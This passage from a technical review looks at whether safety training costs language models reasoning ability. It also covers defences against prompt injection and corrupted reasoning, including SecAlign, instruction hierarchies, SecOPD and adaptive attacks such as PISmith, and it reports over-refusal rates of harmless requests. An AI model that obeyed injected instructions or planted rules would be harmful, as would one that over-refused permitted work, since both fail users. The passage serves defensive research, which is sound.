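With $w=1$ this is the RLHF model, and lowering $w$ moves it back towards the original. Wang, Yu and colleagues note in their 2025 survey (*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*) that a slight loss remains after such remedies.

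Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested versions of both ideas against their own method, gradient projection. Each training step moves a model's weights in the direction that most improves safety, and part of that movement may damage other abilities. The researchers use small sets of general examples to estimate which directions those abilities depend on, then remove that part of the step:

$$\tilde g_{\text{safe}}=g_{\text{safe}}-UU^{\top}g_{\text{safe}}$$

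The vector $g_{\text{safe}}$ is the safety gradient, which determines the step, and the columns of $U$ are the protected directions. Suppose a model had only two weights, and only the second affected general ability. A gradient of $(3,4)$ would then be projected to $(3,0)$.

The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned on safe example answers and then trained with direct preference optimization. Higher scores are better in every column.

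| Version | Safety on harmful requests | Following instructions | General knowledge | Altered wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.8 | 64.3 | 73.5 | 77.6 |
| Safety training alone | 95.5 | 51.9 | 72.1 | 66.9 |
| With weight averaging | 73.4 | 60.4 | 72.9 | 72.3 |
| With general data mixed in | 73.2 | 56.9 | 70.9 | 74.9 |
| With gradient projection | 97.1 | 64.0 | 70.6 | 72.4 |

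Weight averaging and general data recovered some ability but reduced the safety gain by almost half. Gradient projection preserved the safety gain and nearly all of the instruction following, though scores still fell by about three points on general knowledge and five on altered wording.

The average gain that Sun, Zhang and colleagues report makes their method look better than this. That average rises from 34.0% with safety training alone to 42.7% with projection, but about 7.5 of those 8.8 points come from one hard test of factual knowledge. The model's accuracy on that test rose only from 0.5% to 3.0%, but the average is based on proportional changes, so this small increase raises it a lot. The researchers themselves advise readers to look at the individual scores.

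Projection also protects only the abilities that the reference examples cover. Even this protection is approximate, because the formula assumes that each training step has a linear effect, which is accurate only for very small steps. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) analyses the reverse case, in which ordinary fine-tuning damages safety. According to its theory, the curvature of the training objective can turn training towards sensitive directions even when the first steps point away from them. In the experiments on Qwen, projection stopped protecting factual knowledge when the researchers never updated the protected directions, which is consistent with this theory.

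The last column of the table comes closest to measuring robustness. It gives scores on AdvGLUE, a set of language-understanding questions whose wording researchers altered to mislead models. Safety training lowered these scores by 10.6 points for Qwen and 11.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. But Sun, Zhang and colleagues do not report scores on the unaltered questions, so the models may just have become worse at the tasks themselves, as they did at following instructions. Altering a question's wording is also quite different from giving a model a false rule.

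Preference training does not have to cause this drop. Llama's AdvGLUE score rose from 46.3 before any safety training to 49.6 after direct preference optimization with projection, and its safety score rose from 56.6 to 85.9.

### Reasoning training and safety training in sequence

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named the safety tax in *Safety Tax*. They used three open reasoning models, s1.1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B, which other teams had built from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model using different reasoning data. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 safety examples in five passes.

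They compared two kinds of safety data. In their own DirectRefusal set, every harmful question comes with a short, fixed thought and an immediate refusal. In the other, a sample from SafeChain, the model reasons at length about the request before it responds. To measure safety, they asked each model 1,000 harmful questions and had another model judge the answers. The table gives accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the share of harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

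| Stage | s1.1: accuracy (%) | s1.1: harmful (%) | DeepSeek: accuracy (%) | DeepSeek: harmful (%) | LIMO: accuracy (%) | LIMO: harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model | 40.4 | 16.7 | 40.4 | 16.7 | 40.4 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 58.6 | 60.4 | 55.6 | 50.7 | 49.5 | 29.5 |
| Then direct refusals | 35.4 | 0.8 | 40.4 | 6.3 | 34.9 | 1.2 |
| Then safety reasoning | 51.5 | 30.8 | 54.6 | 42.1 | 41.4 | 30.5 |

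Reasoning training made every model more accurate and less safe. Training on direct refusals then almost eliminated harmful answers but greatly reduced accuracy. Averaged over GPQA and two sets of mathematics problems, s1.1's accuracy rose from 40.8% to 63.4% with reasoning training, then fell to 32.5% after training on direct refusals, lower than before the reasoning training. Training on safety reasoning instead left accuracy at 56.3% but removed only about half of the harmful answers.

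The difference between the two datasets may be because a thousand examples of a short, fixed thought could teach a model to think briefly about everything, including mathematics. SafeChain's examples at least preserve a model's habit of reasoning at length.

Training on safety reasoning lowered LIMO's accuracy by eight points without making it safer, which is hard to call a trade-off. DeepSeek lost only one point, although its safety also improved less than s1.1's. Huang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek lost so little because SafeChain's examples came from a related DeepSeek model and so resembled its own reasoning.

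They conclude that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" between reasoning and safety when a model is trained for one and then the other. That conclusion is too strong for an experiment with two datasets and one training method, and their results show that the size of the trade-off depends heavily on the data.

One of their examples shows both kinds of loss. When asked for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word, s1.1 reasoned at length and gave the right answer, which counts as harmful. After training on safety reasoning, it still tried to answer but got the word wrong.

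### Why reasoning training weakens refusals

Harmful examples in the reasoning data don't seem to be the cause. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026), researchers trained small Qwen models on 10,000 reasoning examples with no harmful content. A keyword search flagged 146 of them, nearly all because they mentioned the poison ricin in a chemistry or science question.

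Part of the loss may have little to do with reasoning. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes earlier studies in which fine-tuning ordinary chat models on harmless, unrelated data also weakened their refusals. Any further training may disturb what a model has learned, and the effects of safety training, which often comes last, may be easy to disturb.

*When Thinking Backfires* proposes that reasoning and safety compete for some of the same parts of the network. Its evidence is that the neurons most important for safety changed disproportionately during reasoning training. If the two abilities competed for limited capacity, developers would have to trade one off against the other. But an overlap in today's models might only reflect how they happened to learn.

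Safety is also easy to restore, which is evidence against the idea that reasoning models lose it for lack of capacity. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to make a reasoning model refuse harmful requests again, and suggest that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model still has. Yeonjun In, Wonjoong Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, attribute the danger to the structure of the reasoning, and report strong safety after changing that structure with 1,000 examples. If a model had overwritten its safety training to make room for mathematics, restoring its safety should take more examples than these studies used.

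### Reducing the safety tax

Xie and colleagues followed up on the idea that unfamiliar data causes the damage. Before training s1.1-7B on a set of safety examples, they had the model rewrite the reasoning and answers in its own words. When a rewrite was too long or commented on the task instead of doing it, they used the original text. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and responded safely to 38.3% of harmful prompts.

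| Safety data | Accuracy, original text (%) | Accuracy, rewritten text (%) | Safe responses, original text (%) | Safe responses, rewritten text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting reduced the accuracy loss by 30 points for DirectRefusal but lowered safety by three points. For R1-ACT, it reduced the loss by 21 points without lowering safety. Much of the original accuracy loss therefore brought no gain in safety. The remaining losses are still large, at 9 to 16 points, and the benefit for STAR-1 was small. Rewriting may have changed the length of the reasoning as well as its style, in which case familiarity is only part of the explanation.

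Other researchers have taken this further by training models on text that the models generate themselves. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), the model writes its own safety examples. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) also gives the model feedback on every token of its own attempts. Averaged over five model configurations, *ThinkSafe* did better than SafeChain on both safety and reasoning, and on-policy self-distillation did better than *ThinkSafe* on both, so the older methods had left room for improvement.

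Reinforcement learning is another alternative to imitation. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that it made reasoning models safer than imitation did in most categories of harm. *SAVeR²* combines reinforcement learning with a selective form of gradient projection and trains the model on safety and reasoning problems at the same time. Programs check the model's mathematics and code, while GPT-4o grades its responses to harmful requests on four qualities, such as whether the reasoning agrees with the answer. The safety rewards are therefore "verifiable" in a looser sense than in ordinary RLVR.

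When the safety gradient $g_s$ conflicts with the reasoning gradient $g_r$, the method removes only the conflicting part:

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min\big(0,\langle g_s,g_r\rangle\big)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

The formula changes the safety gradient only when the inner product $\langle g_s,g_r\rangle$ is negative, which means that a step that improves safety would make reasoning worse. Sun, Liu and colleagues prove that any remaining loss in reasoning comes from the curvature that the straight-line approximation ignores, and that small steps limit this loss.

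They applied the method to several DeepSeek reasoning models. In the 7-billion-parameter version, average safety rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, while average general ability fell slightly, from 65.5% to 64.8%. Ability rose slightly in the 1.5-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions.

Some losses don't show in the averages. The 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, and the 14B model's general knowledge score fell by three points. Most of the preserved ability seems to come from parts of the training other than projection, since without projection the 7B model scored only 2.5 points lower on mathematics and 1.2 points lower on coding.

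A larger drawback is over-refusal of harmless requests that look harmful. The original 7B model refused 4.7% of them, and the safety-trained version refused 47.7%. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22.3% but lowered safety by about three points. The headline results for safety and ability seem to come from the version that refused 47.7%, because the safety scores match. Measuring the tax only on mathematics, coding and general knowledge would miss this over-refusal.

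Standard methods of safety training remain costly. *EOPSA* (2026) describes severe losses of reasoning and excessive refusals as their frequent results.

### What a shrinking cost implies

The rewritten R1-ACT data gave the same safety with a smaller loss of ability, so part of the original loss was avoidable. A small part may still be unavoidable. The studies use different models and tests, so a loss of 9 points in one and under 1 point in another don't show progress.

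A model may not have to get worse at mathematics to refuse harmful requests. A developer could keep two versions of s1.1-32B, one from before safety training and one trained on direct refusals, and use a classifier to send mathematics and science problems to the first and everything else to the second. If the classifier can tell the two kinds of prompt apart, the pair would keep the first version's 63.4% accuracy on those problems and be nearly as safe as the second. A single network, if large enough, could in principle learn to do the same.

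This argument fails when the requests look alike. A toxicologist and a poisoner may ask the same question in the same words, and a model that can't check who is asking must help both or refuse both. A trade-off between safety and over-refusal may therefore be partly unavoidable, even if the safety tax on mathematics is not. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) draw a similarly cautious conclusion from the evidence on the alignment tax. They do not assume that the tax is unavoidable, and they recommend measuring ability and safety together.

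Two versions of a model would not help the spam filter, because scam emails with and without a planted rule belong to the same task. The filter has to distinguish the provider's text from the scammer's within one prompt. So the falling safety tax shows that a supposedly unavoidable cost can depend on the training method, but it can't show that the same is true of robustness to manipulated context.

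### Accuracy against robustness in image classifiers

Wang and colleagues trace the safety tax to research on adversarial training, in which engineers train image classifiers on deliberately altered pictures. These classifiers often become less accurate on ordinary pictures. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve accuracy on ordinary pictures when there was little training data, but reduced it when there was more. They also proved that accuracy and robustness can conflict even with unlimited data.

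In their example, each input has a label of $+1$ or $-1$. One sturdy feature, like the sender's address in the spam example, matches the label with probability $p$. Many weak features, like the wording, each lean only slightly towards the label, but together they almost determine it. The attacker can shift every feature by a small amount. This can't disguise the sturdy feature, but it makes the weak ones look exactly as they would if the label were the opposite. If a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then

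$$\text{accuracy under attack}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

A numerical example shows why. Suppose the sturdy feature is right 95% of the time and the classifier is 99% accurate. In the 5% of ordinary cases where the sturdy feature is wrong, the classifier can follow it at most a fifth of the time, or its errors would exceed 1%. In the rest, it must follow the weak features. When the attacker reverses the weak features, the 95% of cases where the sturdy feature is right look identical to the ordinary cases where it was wrong. The classifier therefore again follows the sturdy feature at most a fifth of the time, so its accuracy under attack is at most 19%.

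Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real pictures are not like this. They measured how far apart pictures with different labels are in four standard collections, using the largest change to any one pixel as the distance. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the closest two training pictures with different labels were 0.212 apart, while attacks in experiments usually change pixels by at most 0.031. In all four collections, the smallest distance was at least three times the size of the usual attack, excluding a few duplicates and badly labelled pictures.

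They proved that a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust when the classes are separated in this way. Suppose every cat picture is at least $2r$ away from every dog picture, and the classifier chooses whichever class is nearer. If an attacker moves a cat picture by less than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from the cats and more than $r$ from the dogs, so the answer stays the same. The theorem doesn't apply to the example of Tsipras and colleagues because its classes overlap.

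The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but not how to train one. Building the classifier in the proof would require every possible picture of a cat. In practice, an ordinary network scored 93.8% on CIFAR-10 and 0% under attack, while the most robust network scored 84.5% and 48.6%. Part of this gap came from the training methods. On photographs of house numbers, adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised one robust network's ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise says the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that work on new pictures, and stresses the amount of training data.

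Neither theorem applies directly to manipulated context. The result of Tsipras and colleagues would apply only if the gains from training depended on cues that attackers can forge and the model can't check. The reply would apply in the opposite case, where no permitted manipulation can make two contexts with different right answers look the same. Small changes to pixels don't show which condition holds, because an attacker can add whole paragraphs to an email. That depends on whether the part of the context that the attacker can't change is still enough to determine the right answer.

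A robust solution exists for the spam filter with a planted rule, but not for the agent with the unverifiable refund claim, so a trade-off could be unavoidable in some tasks and avoidable in others. Even where the trade-off is avoidable, training would have to find the robust solution, and image classifiers show that this can be difficult.

### Behaviour that alignment leaves possible

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that if alignment makes a bad behaviour rare but still possible, some prompt will bring it back.

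They treat a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved part $P_+$ and a badly behaved part $P_-$:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

Alignment training makes $\alpha$ small. An attacker then writes sentences typical of the bad part. Each one makes it more likely that the text comes from $P_-$, and the model adjusts its continuation accordingly. On average, the odds of the bad part grow by a factor of at least $e^{\beta}$ per sentence, where $\beta$ measures how distinguishable the two parts are. The bad part therefore dominates after about

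$$n=\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences, where $\epsilon$ is how closely the model's average behaviour must approach the badness guaranteed for $P_-$. With $\beta=5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, a behaviour with a weight of one in a million takes about four sentences to bring out. Making it another million times rarer adds only about three sentences.

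The proof makes the strong assumptions that the bad part behaves badly on average whatever the prompt contains, and that the two parts remain distinguishable however long the text becomes. Wolf and colleagues could not extract such parts from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to behave badly and fed the copy's sentences to the original. The original's behaviour changed after about three sentences, roughly in line with the theory.

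Wolf and colleagues also suggest, as an open conjecture, that RLHF might make bad behaviour easier to reach, which is closer to the idea that helpfulness reduces robustness. In their experiments, the estimate of $\beta$ was about five times higher for the RLHF model than for the base model. Suppose RLHF doubles $\log(1/\alpha)$ from 10 to 20 but raises $\beta$ from 1 to 5. Ignoring the smaller terms, the attacker then needs 4 sentences instead of 10, although the behaviour has become much rarer in normal use. However, they tested only two behaviours, with stand-ins for the bad part, and they note that base models take little effort to provoke. A higher $\beta$ therefore doesn't show that RLHF made bad behaviour easier to reach overall.

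Applying the theorem to planted rules would require defining the bad behaviour as giving the answer the attacker wants, and showing that the model contains a distinguishable part that is misled regardless of what the context says. The attacker also controls only the email, which comes after the provider's instruction. Wolf and colleagues prove that a protective instruction can't guarantee safety, but that it forces the attacker to write more text, roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. Limiting the length of emails might therefore offer some protection.

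The proof also makes a more basic assumption, that the model treats all text, including an email, as evidence about how it should behave, whoever wrote it. If training taught a model to treat an email only as evidence about its sender, more text from the scammer would not necessarily bring out the bad part, and the calculation would no longer apply.

A developer could avoid the theorem's conclusion by removing the bad behaviour completely, so that $\alpha$ is zero, and might hope to do this for a behaviour that is never wanted. But a spam filter has to apply rules it reads in its context, because its provider uses the context to tell it what counts as spam. Removing this behaviour would make the filter useless, so training has to make the behaviour depend on where the rule came from.

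## Whether models can be trained to resist manipulation without losing ability

The last premise of the argument is that developers cannot get the gains in helpfulness and reasoning without making models easier to mislead. It would count against this premise if further training made a model much harder to mislead and left it as capable as before. Several teams have tried to train such a model by exposing it to corrupted reasoning or injected instructions.

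### Recovering from corrupted reasoning

Li and colleagues trace the danger of RLVR to its clean training context and propose training on corrupted context as a remedy. In their method, guided adversarial self-play (GASP), a single model acts as both a polluter that corrupts a partial solution and a solver that tries to reach the right answer anyway.

Each round starts with a mathematics problem that the model reliably solves. The researchers keep the first 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and remove roughly the next tenth. The polluter rewrites the missing piece so that it reads naturally but contains a false statement, for example changing "10 − 1 = 9" to "10 − 1 = 8". The solver continues from there. Only its final answer is checked, and the solver gets a reward of 1 if the answer is right, while the polluter gets the 1 if it is wrong. Training alternates between the two roles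 every five steps, so the corruptions become harder to resist as the solver improves.

The difficulty is that the solver almost never recovers at first. As in R1-Zero's training, the model makes a group of attempts, and training favours those that beat the group's average. If every attempt fails, none beats the average and the model learns nothing. When each attempt recovers with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ attempts contains at least one success is

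$$1-(1-p)^G$$

Li and colleagues use groups of 64. If one attempt in a thousand recovers, only about 6% of the groups contain a success.

They therefore add some imitation. They show the model the original piece and the corrupted one, and have it write a short repair, a few sentences long, that could follow the corrupted piece. Then they train the model to write this repair when it sees only the corrupted piece. Recoveries soon become common enough for the model to learn from the reward, and the weight on imitation falls to zero by the end of training.

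The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. "Reliably solved" problems are those the model got right in all four attempts without any corruption.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted, reliably solved problems (%) | Corrupted, all problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | 14.7 | 7.2 |
| Self-play without repairs | 87.3 | 44.4 | 34.4 |
| Self-play with GPT-5's repairs | 89.9 | 66.9 | 46.4 |
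| Self-play with the model's own repairs (GASP) | 93.7 | 98.7 | 85.7 |

Accuracy and robustness rose together. Training the polluter also mattered, since accuracy on all problems was only 40.2% when the polluter never improved.

It is surprising that repairs from a much stronger model helped less. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5's repairs were worded in ways that the smaller model would rarely use. They calculate that, to a first approximation, imitating a repair $w$ in a corrupted context $s$ raises the success rate in proportion to

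$$\pi_\theta(w\mid s)\;Q(s,w)\;\big\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(w\mid s)\big\|^2$$

Here $\pi_\theta(w\mid s)$ is the probability the model already assigns to the repair, and $Q$ is its chance of reaching the right answer afterwards. The last factor measures how much the repair's probability changes with the model's weights. If two repairs differ only in their probability, the more likely one helps more. But unlikely text often has a larger last factor, so the formula alone doesn't settle which repair helps more, and the experiment is better evidence. GPT-5's repairs also disturbed the model's internal representations more and lowered its accuracy more on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Rewriting safety examples in a model's own words similarly reduced the safety tax.

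The 98.7% should be read with some caution. The solver had not trained against GPT-5, which wrote the corruptions for the test. But like the polluter used in training, GPT-5 replaced a short piece of the solver's own reasoning, at the same four points. A model can check a false sum by redoing it, but a spam filter cannot calculate whether a sentence about links belongs to its provider's policy. Li and colleagues did not test planted rules or false documents. When they showed the trained Qwen3-8B its own wrong solutions and told it they were wrong, it corrected only 10.7% of them, up from 4.2%.

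The gain in clean accuracy is also hard to interpret. The starting score of 84.9% is low for such a reasoning model on grade-school problems. Training capped answers at 1,024 tokens, so part of the gain may come from learning to finish within that limit. The comparison does not include a version trained for equally long on uncorrupted problems, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the corruption.

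GASP removed most of the reasoning models' weakness to one kind of planted reasoning without making them worse at solving the problems. But all four models are small, and most of the tests are mathematical. Without results from before the models were trained to reason, we also can't tell whether RLVR caused the weakness.

### Recovering from unsafe reasoning

Some developers train models to reason about written safety rules before they answer, a method OpenAI calls deliberative alignment. STAR-1, a dataset used in the research on the safety tax, contains examples of this reasoning, which apply a safety policy to a harmful request and end in a refusal.

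Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AdvChain*, argue that such examples don't teach a model what to do after a bad step, because their reasoning never goes wrong. They looked at harmful answers whose reasoning had begun safely, and had GPT-4o rate each step from 1 (safe) to 5 (clearly harmful). The early steps averaged below 1.5, but the last ones often scored above 4. On harmless requests, the reasoning drifted the other way, from a small doubt to a refusal.

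Their remedy is to train on 1,000 examples that each contain a mistake and its correction. In 800, the reasoning starts to justify a harmful request, then notes the danger and returns to a refusal. In the other 200, it starts to refuse a harmless request, then notes that nothing is wrong and helps. To test the result, they took reasoning that had led DeepSeek-R1-7B to refuse, inserted text that turned towards compliance, and had each model continue from there.

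| Version of DeepSeek-R1-7B | Harmful answers after altered reasoning (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 74.7 | 16.8 |
| STAR-1 | 54.7 | 42.0 |
| SafeChain | 44.0 | 28.8 |
| RealSafe-R1 (15,000 examples) | 14.7 | 66.4 |
| AdvChain | 9.3 | 18.0 |

Much of RealSafe-R1's resistance seems to come from general caution, as it refuses two-thirds of the harmless requests. AdvChain resists better and refuses barely more harmless requests than the original model, so its training has done more than make the model more likely to refuse, which was the effect of safety reminders in the experiments by Ri and colleagues.

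The training did little harm to reasoning. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 51.3% to 49.3%, which is less than one problem out of 30, and accuracy on a coding test fell from 37.6% to 36.5%. Accuracy on a broader set of mathematics problems rose slightly.

Zhu and colleagues call their attack adaptive, but they wrote its 150 passages by altering the original model's reasoning, not by searching for passages that would fool the trained model. The attack also succeeds only if the model gives a forbidden answer, so the model can resist it by refusing, which a spam filter with a false step in its reasoning cannot do.

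### Ranking the sources of instructions

GASP and AdvChain teach a model to notice that a step is wrong. A model can also learn to give text less authority based on its source. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed an instruction hierarchy in which the model provider's system message outranks the user's message, and both outrank tool results. OpenAI has since added a level between the provider and the user for developers who build on its models.

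Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule precisely. Let $S_0$ be all possible responses, and let $R_i$ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of source $i$. Starting with the most trusted source, the set of acceptable responses shrinks to

$$S_i=S_{i-1}\cap R_i$$

unless no response satisfies both, in which case the model ignores the conflicting instructions of source $i$ and $S_i=S_{i-1}$.

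A less trusted source can therefore narrow the choice but never overrule a more trusted one.

Suppose the provider tells the spam filter to answer "spam" or "legitimate". If an email contains an instruction to write a poem instead, no response can satisfy both instructions, so the filter ignores the one in the email. But if the email contains a planted rule that messages without links are legitimate, the answer "legitimate" satisfies both the rule and the provider's instruction. Read literally, the formula then has the filter follow the planted rule. The provider can address this by stating that nothing in an email may change the criteria, but the model still has to recognise the planted rule as an attempt to change them.

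Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between sources. The tasks are easy, such as never revealing a PIN or always including the word "kiwi", and a program checks each response. Another model writes the conflicting message, tries it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revises it. A model could do well on many of these tasks by refusing everything, so some tasks contain requests that only look forbidden, such as one for a password that the instructions describe as not confidential.

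The reward is an automatic check, as in RLVR, so the kind of training that supposedly makes models trust their context taught this model when not to trust it. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's internal set of prompt injections, it rose from 44% to 100%. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models, offered them a bonus for success, and let them refine their attempts. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of the tasks before training and 11.7% afterwards, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model.

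| Measure of ability | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Share of chat comparisons won against o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Score for users' preferences | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Reasoning did not get worse, but the two measures closest to what people like in an answer fell by five and six points. The drop could reflect a trade-off between robustness and giving answers people prefer. It could equally come from training on many narrow tasks with rigid formats and only a small set of ordinary ones. More preference training might restore the scores, but it could also undo some of the robustness.

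The choice of tasks had an effect larger than these losses. When the researchers left out the tasks that only look forbidden, robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but helpfulness on safety-related requests dropped from 77.3% to 61.3%. Someone who saw only that version would have concluded that robustness requires a large loss of helpfulness.

*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) also used RLVR to teach Qwen3-8B the hierarchy. Forcing the trained model to think for longer brought no significant further gain. The paper attributes this to the model's reasoning already including the useful extra thought.

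### Preference training used for robustness

Preference training can also teach a model to disregard injected instructions. StruQ, an earlier defence, puts trusted instructions and untrusted data in separately marked parts of the prompt, then fine-tunes the model on examples where the correct answer ignores an instruction injected into the data. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) point out in *SecAlign* that these examples show the model what to do but not what to avoid. An attack optimised against StruQ succeeded more than half the time.

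SecAlign gives the model two responses to each attacked prompt $x$. The safe response carries out the trusted instruction, and the unsafe response obeys the injected one. Let $d_{\text{safe}}$ and $d_{\text{unsafe}}$ be the amounts by which training has raised the log-probability of each response to $x$. Direct preference optimization then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\log\!\Big(1+e^{-\beta\,(d_{\text{safe}}-d_{\text{unsafe}})}\Big)$$

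Before training, neither response's log-probability has changed, so the loss is about 0.69. With $\beta=0.1$, raising the log-probability of the safe response by 10 and lowering that of the unsafe one by 20 reduces the loss to about 0.05. Nobody has to judge which response is better, because that follows from the definition of prompt injection.

In the first tests, on models of about 8 billion parameters, SecAlign did not seem to reduce ability. In *Meta-SecAlign*, an overlapping team (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the share of AgentDojo tasks the model completed when not under attack fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. No injection succeeded, but this is weak evidence of resistance, because a model that completes so few tasks is also unlikely to carry out an attacker's instructions.

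Meta-SecAlign reports two faults in the earlier training examples. The injected instruction nearly always came at the end of the prompt, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction it read, which in an agent's prompt is often the user's request. The example responses also came from an outdated model. Meta-SecAlign instead puts about half of the injections at the start of the data and has the model write its own example responses.

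| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Tasks completed without attack (%) | Injections that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 14.7 |
| SecAlign | 6.2 | 0 |
| Varied positions, old responses | 15.5 | 0 |
| Fixed position, own responses | 15.5 | 0 |
| Varied positions, GPT-5's responses | 57.7 | 7.7 |
| Varied positions, own responses (Meta-SecAlign) | 84.5 | 1.9 |

Either change alone barely helped, but the two together removed the loss. The model's own text worked better than a stronger model's, as in GASP. Only this Llama did better than its untrained version, which had often failed to call a tool or repeated its calls in a loop. Three other models completed one to two percentage points fewer tasks after the training, which is probably a fairer estimate of the ability lost.

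The same paper contains some of the better evidence that, without such training, models that follow instructions better are easier to attack. Chen and colleagues ranked three Llama chat models by how well they follow instructions. Before the training, the top-ranked model was the easiest to attack on every test in the comparison. After the training, attacks succeeded less often against all three. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the results make sense if a model that follows instructions better also follows injected ones better until it learns to tell the two apart.

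Users can also set the strength of the defence by scaling the change that training made to the weights. As they increase it, attacks succeed less often and average usefulness falls only slightly. However, that average weights each test by its number of questions, and AgentDojo has only 97 tasks, compared with thousands of knowledge questions. A severe loss of ability in agent tasks, like the one SecAlign caused, would barely lower the average.

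### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most of these success rates come from fixed attacks, and a defence that does well against those can still fail against an attacker who studies it. When attackers used the internals of the Meta-SecAlign version of Llama 3.3 70B to search for text that would break it, they succeeded 47.1% of the time, compared with 98.1% against the undefended model.

In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested versions of Qwen3.6-27B with a stronger attack called PISmith, which trains a separate attacking model against each target and makes ten attempts per example. Meta-SecAlign had cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 99.4% to 28.9%, but PISmith still succeeded on 94.0% of the examples, compared with 97.9% without any defence.

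They blame the kind of feedback the model gets in training. A response to an attacked prompt may complete the user's task and then carry out the injected one as well. Preference training and ordinary reinforcement learning judge the response as a whole, which doesn't tell the model which part was wrong. SecOPD scores every token. The model in training answers a prompt that contains an injection, while a frozen copy of the original model reads the same prompt without the injection. The score for token $z_t$ is

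$$A_t=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z_t\mid \text{clean prompt},\,z_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(z_t\mid \text{attacked prompt},\,z_{<t})$$

where $z_{<t}$ is the response so far. Suppose the model summarises an email correctly and then starts to obey an instruction inside it. If a word in the summary has probability 0.5 under the model and 0.6 under the frozen copy, it scores about +0.2. The first word of the injected task may have probability 0.5 under the model but only 0.001 under the copy, which has seen no such instruction, and so scores about −6.2. Training keeps the summary and suppresses what follows.

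PISmith's success rate fell to 9.0%, but only to 61.2% against a version trained by reinforcement learning with one score per response. Peng and colleagues report that SecOPD stays within a few percentage points of the undefended model in usefulness. A standard attack on AgentDojo succeeded about as often against SecOPD (4.7%) as against Meta-SecAlign (5.5%), so the improvement is specific to attackers who adapt.

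The 9.0% was measured against one attacker, and Meta-SecAlign looked strong until a better attack appeared. Guo and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained an attacking model against their finished version of GPT-5-Mini. The attacker's success rate started low and kept rising.

Developers have responded by making their own attackers stronger. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained an automated attacker through self-play on a very large scale, then used it to harden GPT-5.6. According to the paper, robustness improves when developers scale up the attacker's search, the self-play training and the range of safety training environments together. GPT-5.6 was still far from fully protected, as the attack success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol in Anthropic's July system card show.

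### Resisting false context while using true context

A model can also resist manipulation by relying less on its context, which would make it worse at using corrections, evidence and ordinary documents. SecOPD and Meta-SecAlign both train a model to respond as if the injected text were absent. This is the right behaviour for an assistant summarising a scam email, but a model translating a document should translate every sentence, including any instructions.

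Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, designed a test that distinguishes ignoring a sentence from handling it correctly. In one example, the task is to list every university in a text, and someone has inserted the question "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that answers the inserted question says "California". One that ignores the question leaves Stanford off the list, and one that treats it as part of the text includes Stanford. An ordinary test of prompt injection would count the last two responses as equally good.

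The researchers built 1,168 such examples from translation, editing, listing and counting tasks. "Security" is the share of responses that did not obey the inserted text, and "fidelity" is the share that did not leave it out.

| Model | Security (%) | Fidelity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8 | 96.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with Meta-SecAlign | 99.3 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.4 | 90.4 |
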